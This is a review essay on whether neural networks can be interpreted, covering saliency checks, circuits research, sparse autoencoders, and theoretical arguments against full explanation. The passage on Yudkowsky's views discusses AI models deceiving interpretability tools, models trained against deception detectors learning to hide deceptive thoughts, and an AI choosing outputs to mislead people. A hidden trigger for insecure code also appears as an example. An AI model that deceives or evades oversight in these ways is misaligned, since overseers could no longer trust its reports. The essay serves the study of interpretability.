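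Some methods produced maps that still looked right after the network's weights were randomised. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0 and 5, and their gradients are 2 and 3. The scores are 0 and 15. If random weights change the gradients to −1 and −2, the scores become 0 and −10. The second pixel still stands out, because the first is black and scores zero whatever its gradient. For a handwritten digit on a black background, the map will therefore show the digit even if the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs of such scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, although a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the original image.

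*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged part of this result. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that one. Guided BackProp and the ordinary gradient both passed, highlighting the object that the network had learned to classify and giving visibly different maps for a random network. The earlier failures therefore depended partly on the images. When a single object fills the picture, a map that traces its outline may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

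Together the two papers show that people cannot judge an explanation by how convincing it looks, and that a method may pass one reasonable check and fail another. This is strong evidence that some popular explanations were unreliable as people were using them, but much weaker evidence that networks cannot be explained, since the gradient passed both sets of checks and a better method might do more. The tests also became useful to optimists. Years later, Korznikov and colleagues used partly random autoencoders to ask the same question about sparse features.

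### Whether a compact description exists

Lillicrap and Kording asked what it would mean to understand a trained network. A programmer can define an image classifier in fewer than 100 lines of code that people can understand. Training then sets millions of weights, and nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They thought real understanding had, at least so far, needed a compact description, and they doubted that one exists for networks that do complex tasks.

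To make their argument, Lillicrap and Kording compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No known short list of rules is enough to play Go well. People have long written instruction books for it, but however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter a great deal. The two researchers expected image recognition and language to resemble Go, because the world is full of particular facts. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children hold them, and that a red one appears in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a model has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording also reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people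 could not understand even the compressed versions.

This is a serious argument that a full account of a frontier model, which stores far more than facts about balloons, would be enormous. It is a weaker argument against partial accounts. Just as a person can understand how a library's catalogue works without reading the books, researchers might learn how a model looks up facts, or whether it reports them honestly, without listing every fact it stores. The argument also assumes that the reader is human. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that future AI systems might understand networks that people could not.

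They called it "presumably hopeless" to communicate a working model of a network's behaviour in complicated domains such as image recognition. Yet they also wrote that it may "eventually be possible" to understand a network trained on ImageNet, since researchers have all the information and can run any experiment they like. They added that it might instead be impossible, in which case people should look for a proof. Others have since tried to supply formal arguments of this kind. They wrote without hedging that nobody familiar with the methods of 2019 would claim a good understanding of AlphaGo, which plays Go, or of the language model GPT-2.

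### A research programme built on the opposite bet

In 2017, the US military's research agency, DARPA, was funding research to make AI explainable. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation about the programme, Gunning (2017) called machine learning models "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand", and treated this as a problem to solve. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, set out three lines of work: learning more explainable models, designing ways to present explanations, and studying the psychology of what makes an explanation effective.

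DARPA assumed the trade-off that Rudin disputed when it founded the programme. Its 2016 call for proposals contained a chart on which more accurate methods were less explainable. Rudin observed that the chart had no scale on either axis and was not based on data.

When the programme's four years of research ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) published an article that they presented as a review of its successes and failures. They gave its goal as helping end users to "understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They did not call the problem solved or insoluble. In May 2022, a project summary from the U.S. Department of Defense still referred to the "current inability" of autonomous systems to explain their decisions, but that phrase echoes the 2017 presentation and may be a leftover, so it is weak evidence of what the programme achieved. The programme's standard was usefulness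 to the people who operate a system, so an explanation could meet it by helping a soldier decide when to rely on a machine, even if it did not faithfully describe the network's computation.

### Was it conventional wisdom that the task was impossible?

Amodei wrote in 2025, without citing anyone, that "the conventional wisdom for decades" was that it was impossible to work out what these models were thinking and that they were inscrutable black boxes. The part about black boxes is easy to support, since Breiman, Rudin and DARPA's staff all used that term or something close to it, and Lillicrap and Kording described the same opacity at length.

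Claims that understanding deep networks is impossible are much harder to find in print. Breiman recommended trying to understand accurate models after building them. Lipton wanted clearer definitions and better evidence. Rudin came nearest to a flat denial, but argued against simplified imitations of models and in favour of using other models. Lillicrap and Kording raised impossibility as one of several possible outcomes. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) noted that researchers know every connection in an artificial network and its whole training history, yet still have to ask what it would mean to understand it. The essay recommended addressing that question directly, because the answer might change how people study brains.

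Researchers had also been looking inside networks throughout the period. Barez and colleagues trace this work to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn neurons that encode interpretable features of concepts. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small language network as it read a sentence word by word. Others in the 1990s converted recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, into finite state automata, which are explicit lists of states and rules for moving between them. By 2016 researchers had found neurons in larger recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. These were partial results on models far smaller than today's, but thirty years of such work suggests that the researchers doing it didn't think the task was impossible.

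Amodei may still be right about what researchers generally believed. People often express conventional wisdom in conversation and in their choice of what to work on, and are more careful in print. Rudin reported that belief in the accuracy trade-off had led many researchers not to attempt an interpretable model, which shows how a pessimistic assumption can spread without anyone defending it. But "impossible" is too strong a description of the published record. The usual written view was that deep networks were opaque, existing explanations were poor, and accurate predictions were often sufficient. Few authors wrote "never", so a success on a production model contradicts fewer explicit predictions than Amodei's account suggests.

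## Hopes for reverse-engineering networks, and doubts among AI safety researchers

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI called Clarity in 2019, openly disagreed with the view that neural networks would stay opaque. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub (2019), summarized Olah's opinions in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after a long exchange with him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Hubinger wrote that Olah differed from many others in AI safety in thinking that very strong interpretability was possible at all. He presented the summary as his own interpretation, and Olah replied that it was "pretty accurate".

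### Turning a network into readable code

Olah hoped to translate trained networks into code that people could read, much like running a compiler backwards to turn machine instructions into a programmer's code. He accepted that the code might run to millions of lines, like the Linux kernel, but he expected it to be faithful to the network. Networks seemed to him to learn meaningful features, and he thought people could inspect every neuron if they were willing to put in the effort.

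In the comments, Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant. He doubted that the code could match the network's outputs exactly, since networks work with continuous quantities and code like Linux is discrete. He also wasn't sure how the code could capture only what was important. Gabriel Goh, a member of Clarity, answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". Researchers could round the weights or delete those that made no difference, but Goh's team did not want interpretable approximations. He added that people can understand numerical algorithms as well as discrete ones.

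Goh's definition makes the hope testable, because anyone could swap in the readable version and measure the accuracy. It requires both coverage and faithfulness. The GPT-4 autoencoder fell well short of that standard, since the model's predictions became much worse when researchers replaced the activations at just one layer. But neither Olah nor Goh gave a date, so this shortfall doesn't prove them wrong.

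### Three claims about features and circuits

In March 2020 Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, in which they reduced their programme to three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks, which they called universality.

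"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) described its three claims about neural networks as "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists kept the first two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Many researchers at the time doubted that neurons detect anything as meaningful as an ear or a car, and some thought image classifiers mainly recognised textures. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction in the space of neuron activations, was understandable. Their discovery of high-low frequency detectors partly addresses the worry that they saw what they expected to see, because these neurons confused them at first. Each responds when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the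 other side is smooth, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Their circuits were also tidier than they had expected. InceptionV1 has one pathway for dog heads facing left and another for those facing right. The two inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could instead have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. But Olah and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and even in the curve detectors they found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

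"Zoom In" had the least evidence for its claim of universality, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and called that evidence anecdotal. It reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all image classifiers. If universality were mostly false, it said, researchers would have to focus on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Frontier models have not stopped changing, so whether interpretability scales to them depends a good deal on universality.

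Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a "major challenge". They hoped either to train networks without them or to "unfold" a network so that each mixed neuron became several pure features. Bricken and colleagues later gave up on the first idea and used a version of the second, the sparse autoencoder. The original hope was vague, but it pointed towards a method that researchers later applied to production models.

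Hubinger called the claims in the essay by Olah and colleagues "specific, concrete, testable" when he recommended it. That description fits universality, at least feature by feature, since anyone can look for curve detectors in another model. The other two claims are harder to judge because they don't specify how many features and circuits people can understand, or how well. The work on InceptionV1 supports them for parts of one model. The essay also makes a bolder forecast that, with enough effort, people could break down statements about a model's overall behaviour into statements about circuits. That would require coverage as well as faithfulness, and the essay again gave no date or measure of success.

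### Whether better models are easier to read

Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, up to a point. Hubinger described a graph Olah liked to use, plotting models' interpretability against their strength. Interpretability starts high for simple models such as linear regression, because people can read their coefficients. It falls for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. It rises again as capacity grows and the concepts become crisper, until around human-level performance. Beyond that point, Olah guessed that models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien to people.

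His evidence came from image classifiers, where he had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older, weaker AlexNet. If the graph was right, interpretability would still be useful for AGI, though perhaps not for systems far beyond it. Hubinger thought even the final decline might not happen if AI helped people interpret the model.

When asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation". He supposed that it had abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. *AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, contains a similar forecast, made without knowledge of Olah's views, that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts that people can understand.

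Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed Hubinger's post and thought the evidence for the graph was weak. He argued that a classifier may seem to use human concepts, but nobody can reason about them with much confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. His more basic objection was that a concept can be easy to understand and still be hard to find. People easily understand one another's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry. Filan considered doubts about its tractability the strongest argument against this research, and he did not expect the manual inspection in *Zoom In* to scale.

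Filan's forecast about manual inspection has held up so far, since the researchers who studied GPT-4 trained an autoencoder to find features instead of inspecting neurons one by one. Filan did not predict that automatic methods would fail, though. Olah's graph is much harder to judge because it has no agreed measure of interpretability. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. This does not necessarily count against Olah, because a larger model could have more concepts and each could still be clearer.

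Olah had heard the objection that language models, very large models or models that plan would be different from the ones he had studied. He thought it was reasonable and admitted that his work might stop making progress. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he worried that critics were changing their standard for success. He cited no source for his recollection of 2013, just as Amodei cited none for his remark about conventional wisdom. Olah also said that he was probably motivated more by the beauty of what he found than by optimism.

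### Anthropic's claim about engineering

Four years later the optimists sounded more confident. In October 2023, Anthropic announced the results of Bricken and colleagues in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* and said it felt for the first time that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science".

This confidence came from Anthropic's new method for dealing with superposition, which had been a serious roadblock. The autoencoder had split the small model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator, who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, found the features much more interpretable. Many of the same features also appeared in different models, which is some support for universality. All this evidence came from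 small models, and Anthropic acknowledged that frontier models were many times larger and substantially more complicated.

Anthropic's statement set no date and didn't define "interpreting". It correctly forecast that the method could be applied to large models, since researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet within a year. The work took a lot of engineering, as suggested by the title of Anthropic's follow-up article, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. But it looks doubtful that the same method would explain a large model if simply scaled up. Korznikov and colleagues showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features, and it isn't obvious that more computing power would fix that. Still, Anthropic said only that engineering was the *next* primary obstacle, which left room for scientific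 ones to return. A later review of the announcement by Bricken and colleagues called sparse autoencoders "highly imperfect" but the "best current bet" for finding the concepts in a model's activations.

### Yudkowsky's "giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022, his *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) listed reasons for expecting such AI to kill everyone, several of which concern interpretability. "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices," he wrote, referring to the grids of numbers that make up a network. He added that graphs of a model's attention did not help determine whether it was planning to kill people.

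That complaint was about the methods of 2022 and doesn't by itself imply a prediction about later ones. But Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's thoughts would not be built from human concepts. He wrote that whatever GPT-3 was thinking was very likely so alien that it would not translate well into human terms, even if people could see the thoughts behind the numbers. This conflicts with Olah's graph, in which models become easier to interpret until they reach about human level.

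The evidence from production models so far at least partly favours Olah. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and another Claude model used Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, both ordinary human concepts. But researchers recognise familiar concepts more easily than strange ones, so they may have found the familiar ones first. Yudkowsky later asked on the forecasting site Manifold whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would have transparency into any useful internal pattern in a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He would not count a stored fact about where the Eiffel Tower stands, because early AI programs could represent such facts. People could still argue over what counts as unfamiliar.

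Yudkowsky doubted that people would overcome the difficulties of interpretability in time, but he did not claim that doing so was impossible. The version of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website says that none of the difficulties it lists would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thought the first attempt to control a sufficiently dangerous AI had to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. People would therefore have to overcome the difficulties before dangerous AI arrives, and the list does not give a year for that.

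He also argued that interpretability might not help much even if it worked. If researchers discovered that a moderately capable AI was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't, and if one company refused to run the system, a competitor might build something similar two years later. Olah saw more value in such a discovery, because a check before release would let developers throw out a bad model and try again, as long as the model wasn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Checking every new attempt might help developers make progress even without a theory of how to build a safe model, but it wouldn't address the risk from competitors who don't check.

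Yudkowsky also argued that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, they may get fewer deceptive thoughts or ones that are harder to detect. Olah hoped to use interpretability tools to give models feedback on how they reached their answers, but he and his co-authors had already warned, in a passage that Hubinger quoted, that this could lead to a model fooling them. The risk is much smaller if developers use such tools only to check models and not to train them.

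Yudkowsky's remaining worry was that even with a perfect tool, people could read a very capable AI's full plan and not foresee its effects, because the AI may know facts about the world that they don't. If so, a method could pass the tests of coverage and faithfulness but still fail on reliability. This doesn't make behavioural tests a better option, because Yudkowsky also thought that an AI aware of its situation could choose its outputs to deceive people.

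### Whether the research produces useful tools

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, began a twelve-part series with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), which claimed that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". He admitted that the wording was meant to provoke. He wanted good interpretability tools, because tests can miss serious flaws in a model, but the field had produced more than 5,000 papers and few practical tools for engineers.

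Casper blamed this partly on how researchers worked. They picked out their most attractive examples, studied toy tasks whose solutions a person could easily guess, and relied on large amounts of expert labour. Someone has to think of a hypothesis about what a circuit does before anyone can test it, and he thought mechanistic interpretability might never scale unless that step was automated. One reader replied that full automation was unnecessary as long as human labour grew much more slowly than the network. If labour grew with the logarithm of a network's size, going from a million parameters to a billion would take only 50% more work, since the base-10 logarithm rises from 6 to 9.

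Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested several reasons why useful tools might be missing. Researchers might have a clear plan that still needed some components, they might have only a rough feeling that this sort of work had to be helpful, or they might do it because it was interesting or prestigious. Greenblatt thought that relying on a rough feeling was very common, and it worried him somewhat because it could misdirect effort. The other reasons worried him less. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later changed his approach, gave a solution to superposition as an example of a missing component, since researchers needed one before they could really grapple with circuits in language models. Eight months later Anthropic announced progress on that problem, so the practical tools built since then are a reasonable test of Nanda's answer. Greenblatt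 also agreed with Casper to some extent, and found it plausible that too much effort was going into interpretability.

Casper judged interpretability by its usefulness. He set no date, and "not very productive" is too loose for any single result to refute, but he did try to make the question measurable. He helped develop a benchmark of whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are flaws deliberately hidden in a network, and discussed it on a podcast with Filan (2023). He also thought interpretability was unlikely to prove that a model would never do something, because tiny changes to an input, often too small for people to notice, can make a network behave in completely unexpected ways. The dispute over the value of the research was still going on two years later, when Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued against the research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

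The title of Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, also concerns usefulness. A theory of impact is an account of how research would do good, in this case by making AI safer. Hubinger had listed four for Olah's work. Developers could use interpretability to audit models before release, to design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, or to give models feedback on their reasoning. They could also learn about the world by studying what a model had learned, without letting it act. Filan doubted this last idea because, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the internals of Go programs, although players had learned plenty from the programs' moves. Objections of this kind could hold even if researchers could explain a frontier model completely. The claim in Segerie's title, for example, could still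 be true if cheaper methods made the model just as safe. One or two successful applications wouldn't refute it either, because it covers only "almost every" theory.

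## Theoretical arguments that large networks cannot be explained

Some critics argue from general principles that nobody could completely explain a large network, or at least that nobody could use the explanation. Of the four arguments below, the one from computational complexity comes closest to the kind of proof that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind. None of them rules out useful partial understanding. They are stronger objections to relying on interpretability to declare a model safe, because that requires knowing about the model's rare behaviour as well as its usual behaviour.

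### Compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any description of an advanced model short enough for a person to use must leave out most of the model. The model's weights take up terabytes, but people can only work with much shorter descriptions, ideally short enough to hold in short-term memory. A paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, a vastly smaller model could probably do the same, and the large one would have been unnecessary.

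They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the task "would have been a solved problem ages ago". They also worry that a short description of a model would mostly leave out edge cases, which are harder to summarise than general patterns and are often where the risks are. For example, a summary could correctly describe how a model handles almost every request but omit the one trigger that makes it write insecure code.

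The best reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it is too long to hold in short-term memory. Nobody can hold the whole Linux kernel in mind, but programmers can repair it because they read the part that concerns them and rely on brief descriptions of the rest. Olah expected explanations of neural networks to work the same way. People also rarely need to know everything about a model. For example, suppose a network scores loan applications from a thousand inputs, including the postcode, and every weight leading out of the postcode input is zero. The statement "The score never depends on the postcode field" is then true of every possible application. A short statement about a huge model can therefore cover all the edge cases, though frontier models seldom have such clean structure.

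Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the closely related claim that faithful explanations grow with the complexity of a system until they are useless. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't really answer the argument, because having access to every weight doesn't shorten the explanation.

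If the compression argument is sound, it rules out complete coverage, at least in any form that one person could understand, and makes reliability doubtful. It doesn't affect application or usefulness, and a partial description can still be faithful to what it covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this. They want AI researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and alters those patterns, for example to make a model more honest. This approach differs less from mechanistic interpretability than they suggest, because a feature is also a pattern across many neurons.

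They object mainly to attempts to rebuild a model's reasoning from its smallest parts. They call a full account of that reasoning "likely intractable" and advise people to plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail. They give no date for this forecast, which is based on disappointing practical results as well as the argument about model size.

### Computational irreducibility

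A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Rule 128 is easy to predict. A cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so a run of 1s loses a cell at each end with every step. One can tell without computing each step that a run of 100 will be gone after 50. But Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and there is no general shortcut for predicting it.

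In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist Stephen Wolfram applied the idea of computational irreducibility to neural networks. He argues that training keeps whatever works, whether or not a person could follow it, and that much of what works is irreducible. People can trace every step of an irreducible process, but they won't get a "global human-level explanation" of why it succeeds. He thinks a network restricted to understandable processes would lose much of its power. He compares a trained network to a wall built from stones that were lying around, whose pattern can be explained only by which stones were available.

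The argument's weak point is its claim that trained networks rely on irreducible processes. Wolfram expects this but doesn't prove it, and his evidence comes from models much simpler than ordinary neural networks.

The argument is more worrying for an AI that acts in the world, because its behaviour also depends on its surroundings. Even researchers who knew its internals perfectly might have to run it in each new environment to see what it would do, which they would want to avoid if the system were dangerous.

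A good answer comes from physics. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, observed that people rarely need to predict every detail. They merged neighbouring cells of an automaton into blocks and looked for a new rule that the blocks obey. If $f$ is the original rule, $g$ the rule for blocks, $C$ the merging step and $a$ the starting row, they required

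$$C(f^{\,Tt}(a)) = g^{\,t}(C(a))$$

for every starting row and every number of steps $t$. Here $T$ is the number of original steps that correspond to one step of the blocks. In other words, running the detailed system and then blurring the result must give the same answer as blurring first and running the simpler system.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns whose fine detail looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave a group the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups follow rule 128 exactly, taking one step for every three steps of rule 146. So people can still predict when a large block of 1s will disappear. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules, although many were no simpler than the originals.

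However, nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible, and the only predictable version of it they found was trivial, because every cell turned to 0 after one step. Their work shows that an irreducible system can have predictable aspects, but not that those aspects will interest anyone. Wolfram agrees that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of predictable behaviour, and he leaves open whether the pockets in machine learning systems are ones people want to know about. Some apparently are, since the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin is simple and is also what a person would ask about.

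Irreducibility also limits prediction more than explanation. Researchers can run a language model repeatedly and study afterwards how it reached an answer, so the argument doesn't rule out application or faithfulness. If the argument is sound, it rules out complete coverage by a high-level account, and reliability in the sense of guarantees about untested situations. Rough predictions can still be very useful, as when someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can be sure that it will beat a beginner.

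### Computational complexity

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved theorems about how hard it is to find circuits, which they treat as subsets of the neurons in an MLP. In one of their problems, the task is to find a circuit, within a given maximum size, that produces the network's output on a given input when all the other neurons are removed. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it and comparing the outputs. Finding one is harder, because a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets, which is about $10^{15}$ for 50 neurons and about $10^{154}$ for the 512 in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied.

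Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so even an algorithm that avoids trying every possibility is unlikely to be fast in every case. ("Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^3$.) Nobody knows such an algorithm for any of the many NP-complete problems. Finding one would yield fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

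The task is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking one candidate then means ruling out a mismatch on every input, and 100 on-off inputs have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations. The problem stays hard even for shallow networks, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size (again assuming what most computer scientists believe). Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-complete too. The same three researchers had written in 2024, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, that basic questions of this kind are "infeasibly demanding to answer even approximately".

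A sceptic who concludes from these theorems that interpretability cannot scale must also make two doubtful assumptions: that trained networks are as hard as the worst cases, and that researchers need the circuits in question.

The theorems imply that any fast algorithm will fail on some networks, but those may not be networks that anyone would train. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet existing software handles many practical cases reasonably well. Researchers could translate the search for a circuit on a single input into a satisfiability problem and use that software. Trained networks might also have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but say that the evidence so far is against it, since existing search methods often disagree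 with one another or find circuits that aren't faithful. Poor methods could also produce those failures, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Researchers can also look for a circuit that need not be the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues define a "quasi-minimal" circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Such a circuit is easy to find. Researchers can remove neurons from the network one at a time, in any order, and check the output after each removal. If the output is wrong once no neurons are left, some removal must have been the first to make it wrong. The neurons present just before that removal form the circuit, and the neuron removed is the essential one. With 512 neurons, this takes at most 512 checks.

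The resulting circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery, in which programs typically delete one component at a time. These programs can find interesting circuits, but the circuits are often larger than necessary and may fail on untested inputs. The researchers conclude that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability: Automated Circuit Discovery with Provable Guarantees* (2026).

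If the worst cases are typical, the complexity argument blocks faithfulness in the strict sense of a small circuit that provably matches the model on every input. It also blocks reliability for anyone who needs that proof, and application for methods that search exactly. It doesn't block probes, or imperfect circuits that researchers have tested on the inputs they care about. The proofs are about single neurons in MLPs, so they are relevant to neuron-by-neuron searches in language models, which contain MLPs. Searches among attention heads or learned features need their own analysis.

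### Non-identifiability

A successful search may find only one of several circuits that fit the model's behaviour. Researchers usually accept a circuit because it reproduces that behaviour and passes some experiments. If several circuits would pass, passing doesn't show that any one of them is *the* explanation.

A small network illustrates the problem. It detects whether exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. Its four hidden neurons stand for "either on", "both on", "only A" and "only B", and each outputs 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. The output neuron subtracts "both on" from "either on", adds "only A" and "only B", and outputs yes if the total is above 0.5.

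| A | B | Either on | Both on | Only A | Only B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If a researcher disables "only A" and "only B", the totals of 2 fall to 1 and every answer stays the same. The researcher might conclude that the network checks whether either switch is on and then excludes the case where both are. A colleague who disables "either on" and "both on" instead will also see every answer stay the same, and might conclude that the network detects a switch that is on by itself. The two circuits share no neurons, but each gives the right answer on every possible input and needs all of its neurons to do so. The researchers would also disagree about where the network represents that exactly one switch is on.

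Labels can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the circuit. A neuron that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and". Someone who reads 1 as false and 0 as true could say just as accurately that it computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

Real models also have this kind of redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Adolfi and colleagues showed that counting the circuits that fit is intractable in general, so researchers can't easily find out how many alternatives a circuit has.

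The best reply is that people who want to predict or control a model don't need a unique explanation. If two explanations predict different results for some experiment, researchers can run it to test them. In the switch network, they could turn on A alone and force the "both on" neuron to 1. Someone who knew only about "either on" and "both on" would expect a total of 0 and the answer "no". The real total is 1 because "only A" is still active, so the answer stays "yes", which reveals the missing half of the mechanism. If two explanations agree about every possible experiment, as the "and" and "or" readings do, they describe the same mechanism in different words, and researchers can use either one.

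Researchers can run only a tiny fraction of the possible experiments on a frontier model. Two explanations could fit the results of all those experiments and still imply different behaviour on a trigger that nobody has tried. Because of this non-identifiability, researchers cannot make the most ambitious claim of faithfulness, that they have found the one correct account of a computation. It also makes explanations less reliable. It matters much less for usefulness, because someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour can check whether the behaviour changed.

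## Experiments on small models

Researchers have also run experiments, because theorems about worst cases don't show how hard trained networks are to explain. They started with models small enough for them to check an explanation thoroughly. Some of the resulting explanations are very good, but their implications for frontier models are much less clear.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers had suspected for years that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons, before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it clearly. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they invented the features themselves. Each input was a list of $n$ features. Each feature was zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with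 $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^T\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $\mathbf{h}$ the compressed version, $\mathbf{x}'$ the reconstructed input and $\mathbf{b}$ a list of constants. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and without it, storing more than $m$ features never helps. Training reduced the squared error, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

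In the simplest case, two features share one number. If $W = (1, -1)$, the first feature raises the number and the second lowers it. When the first is 0.8 and the second is 0, the stored number is 0.8, and the network correctly rebuilds ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0. When the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the stored number is 0.3, and the network wrongly rebuilds 0.3 and 0, an error called interference.

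Whether sharing reduces the error depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose both matter equally and each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, independently of the other. With this $W$ and no constants, sharing causes errors only when both are active, and the squared error averages $p^2/3$. If the network instead stores only the first feature and always outputs the average for the second, the error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. When each feature is active one time in ten, the error is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 with one feature dropped. When both are always active, the errors are about 0.33 and 0.08.

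Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

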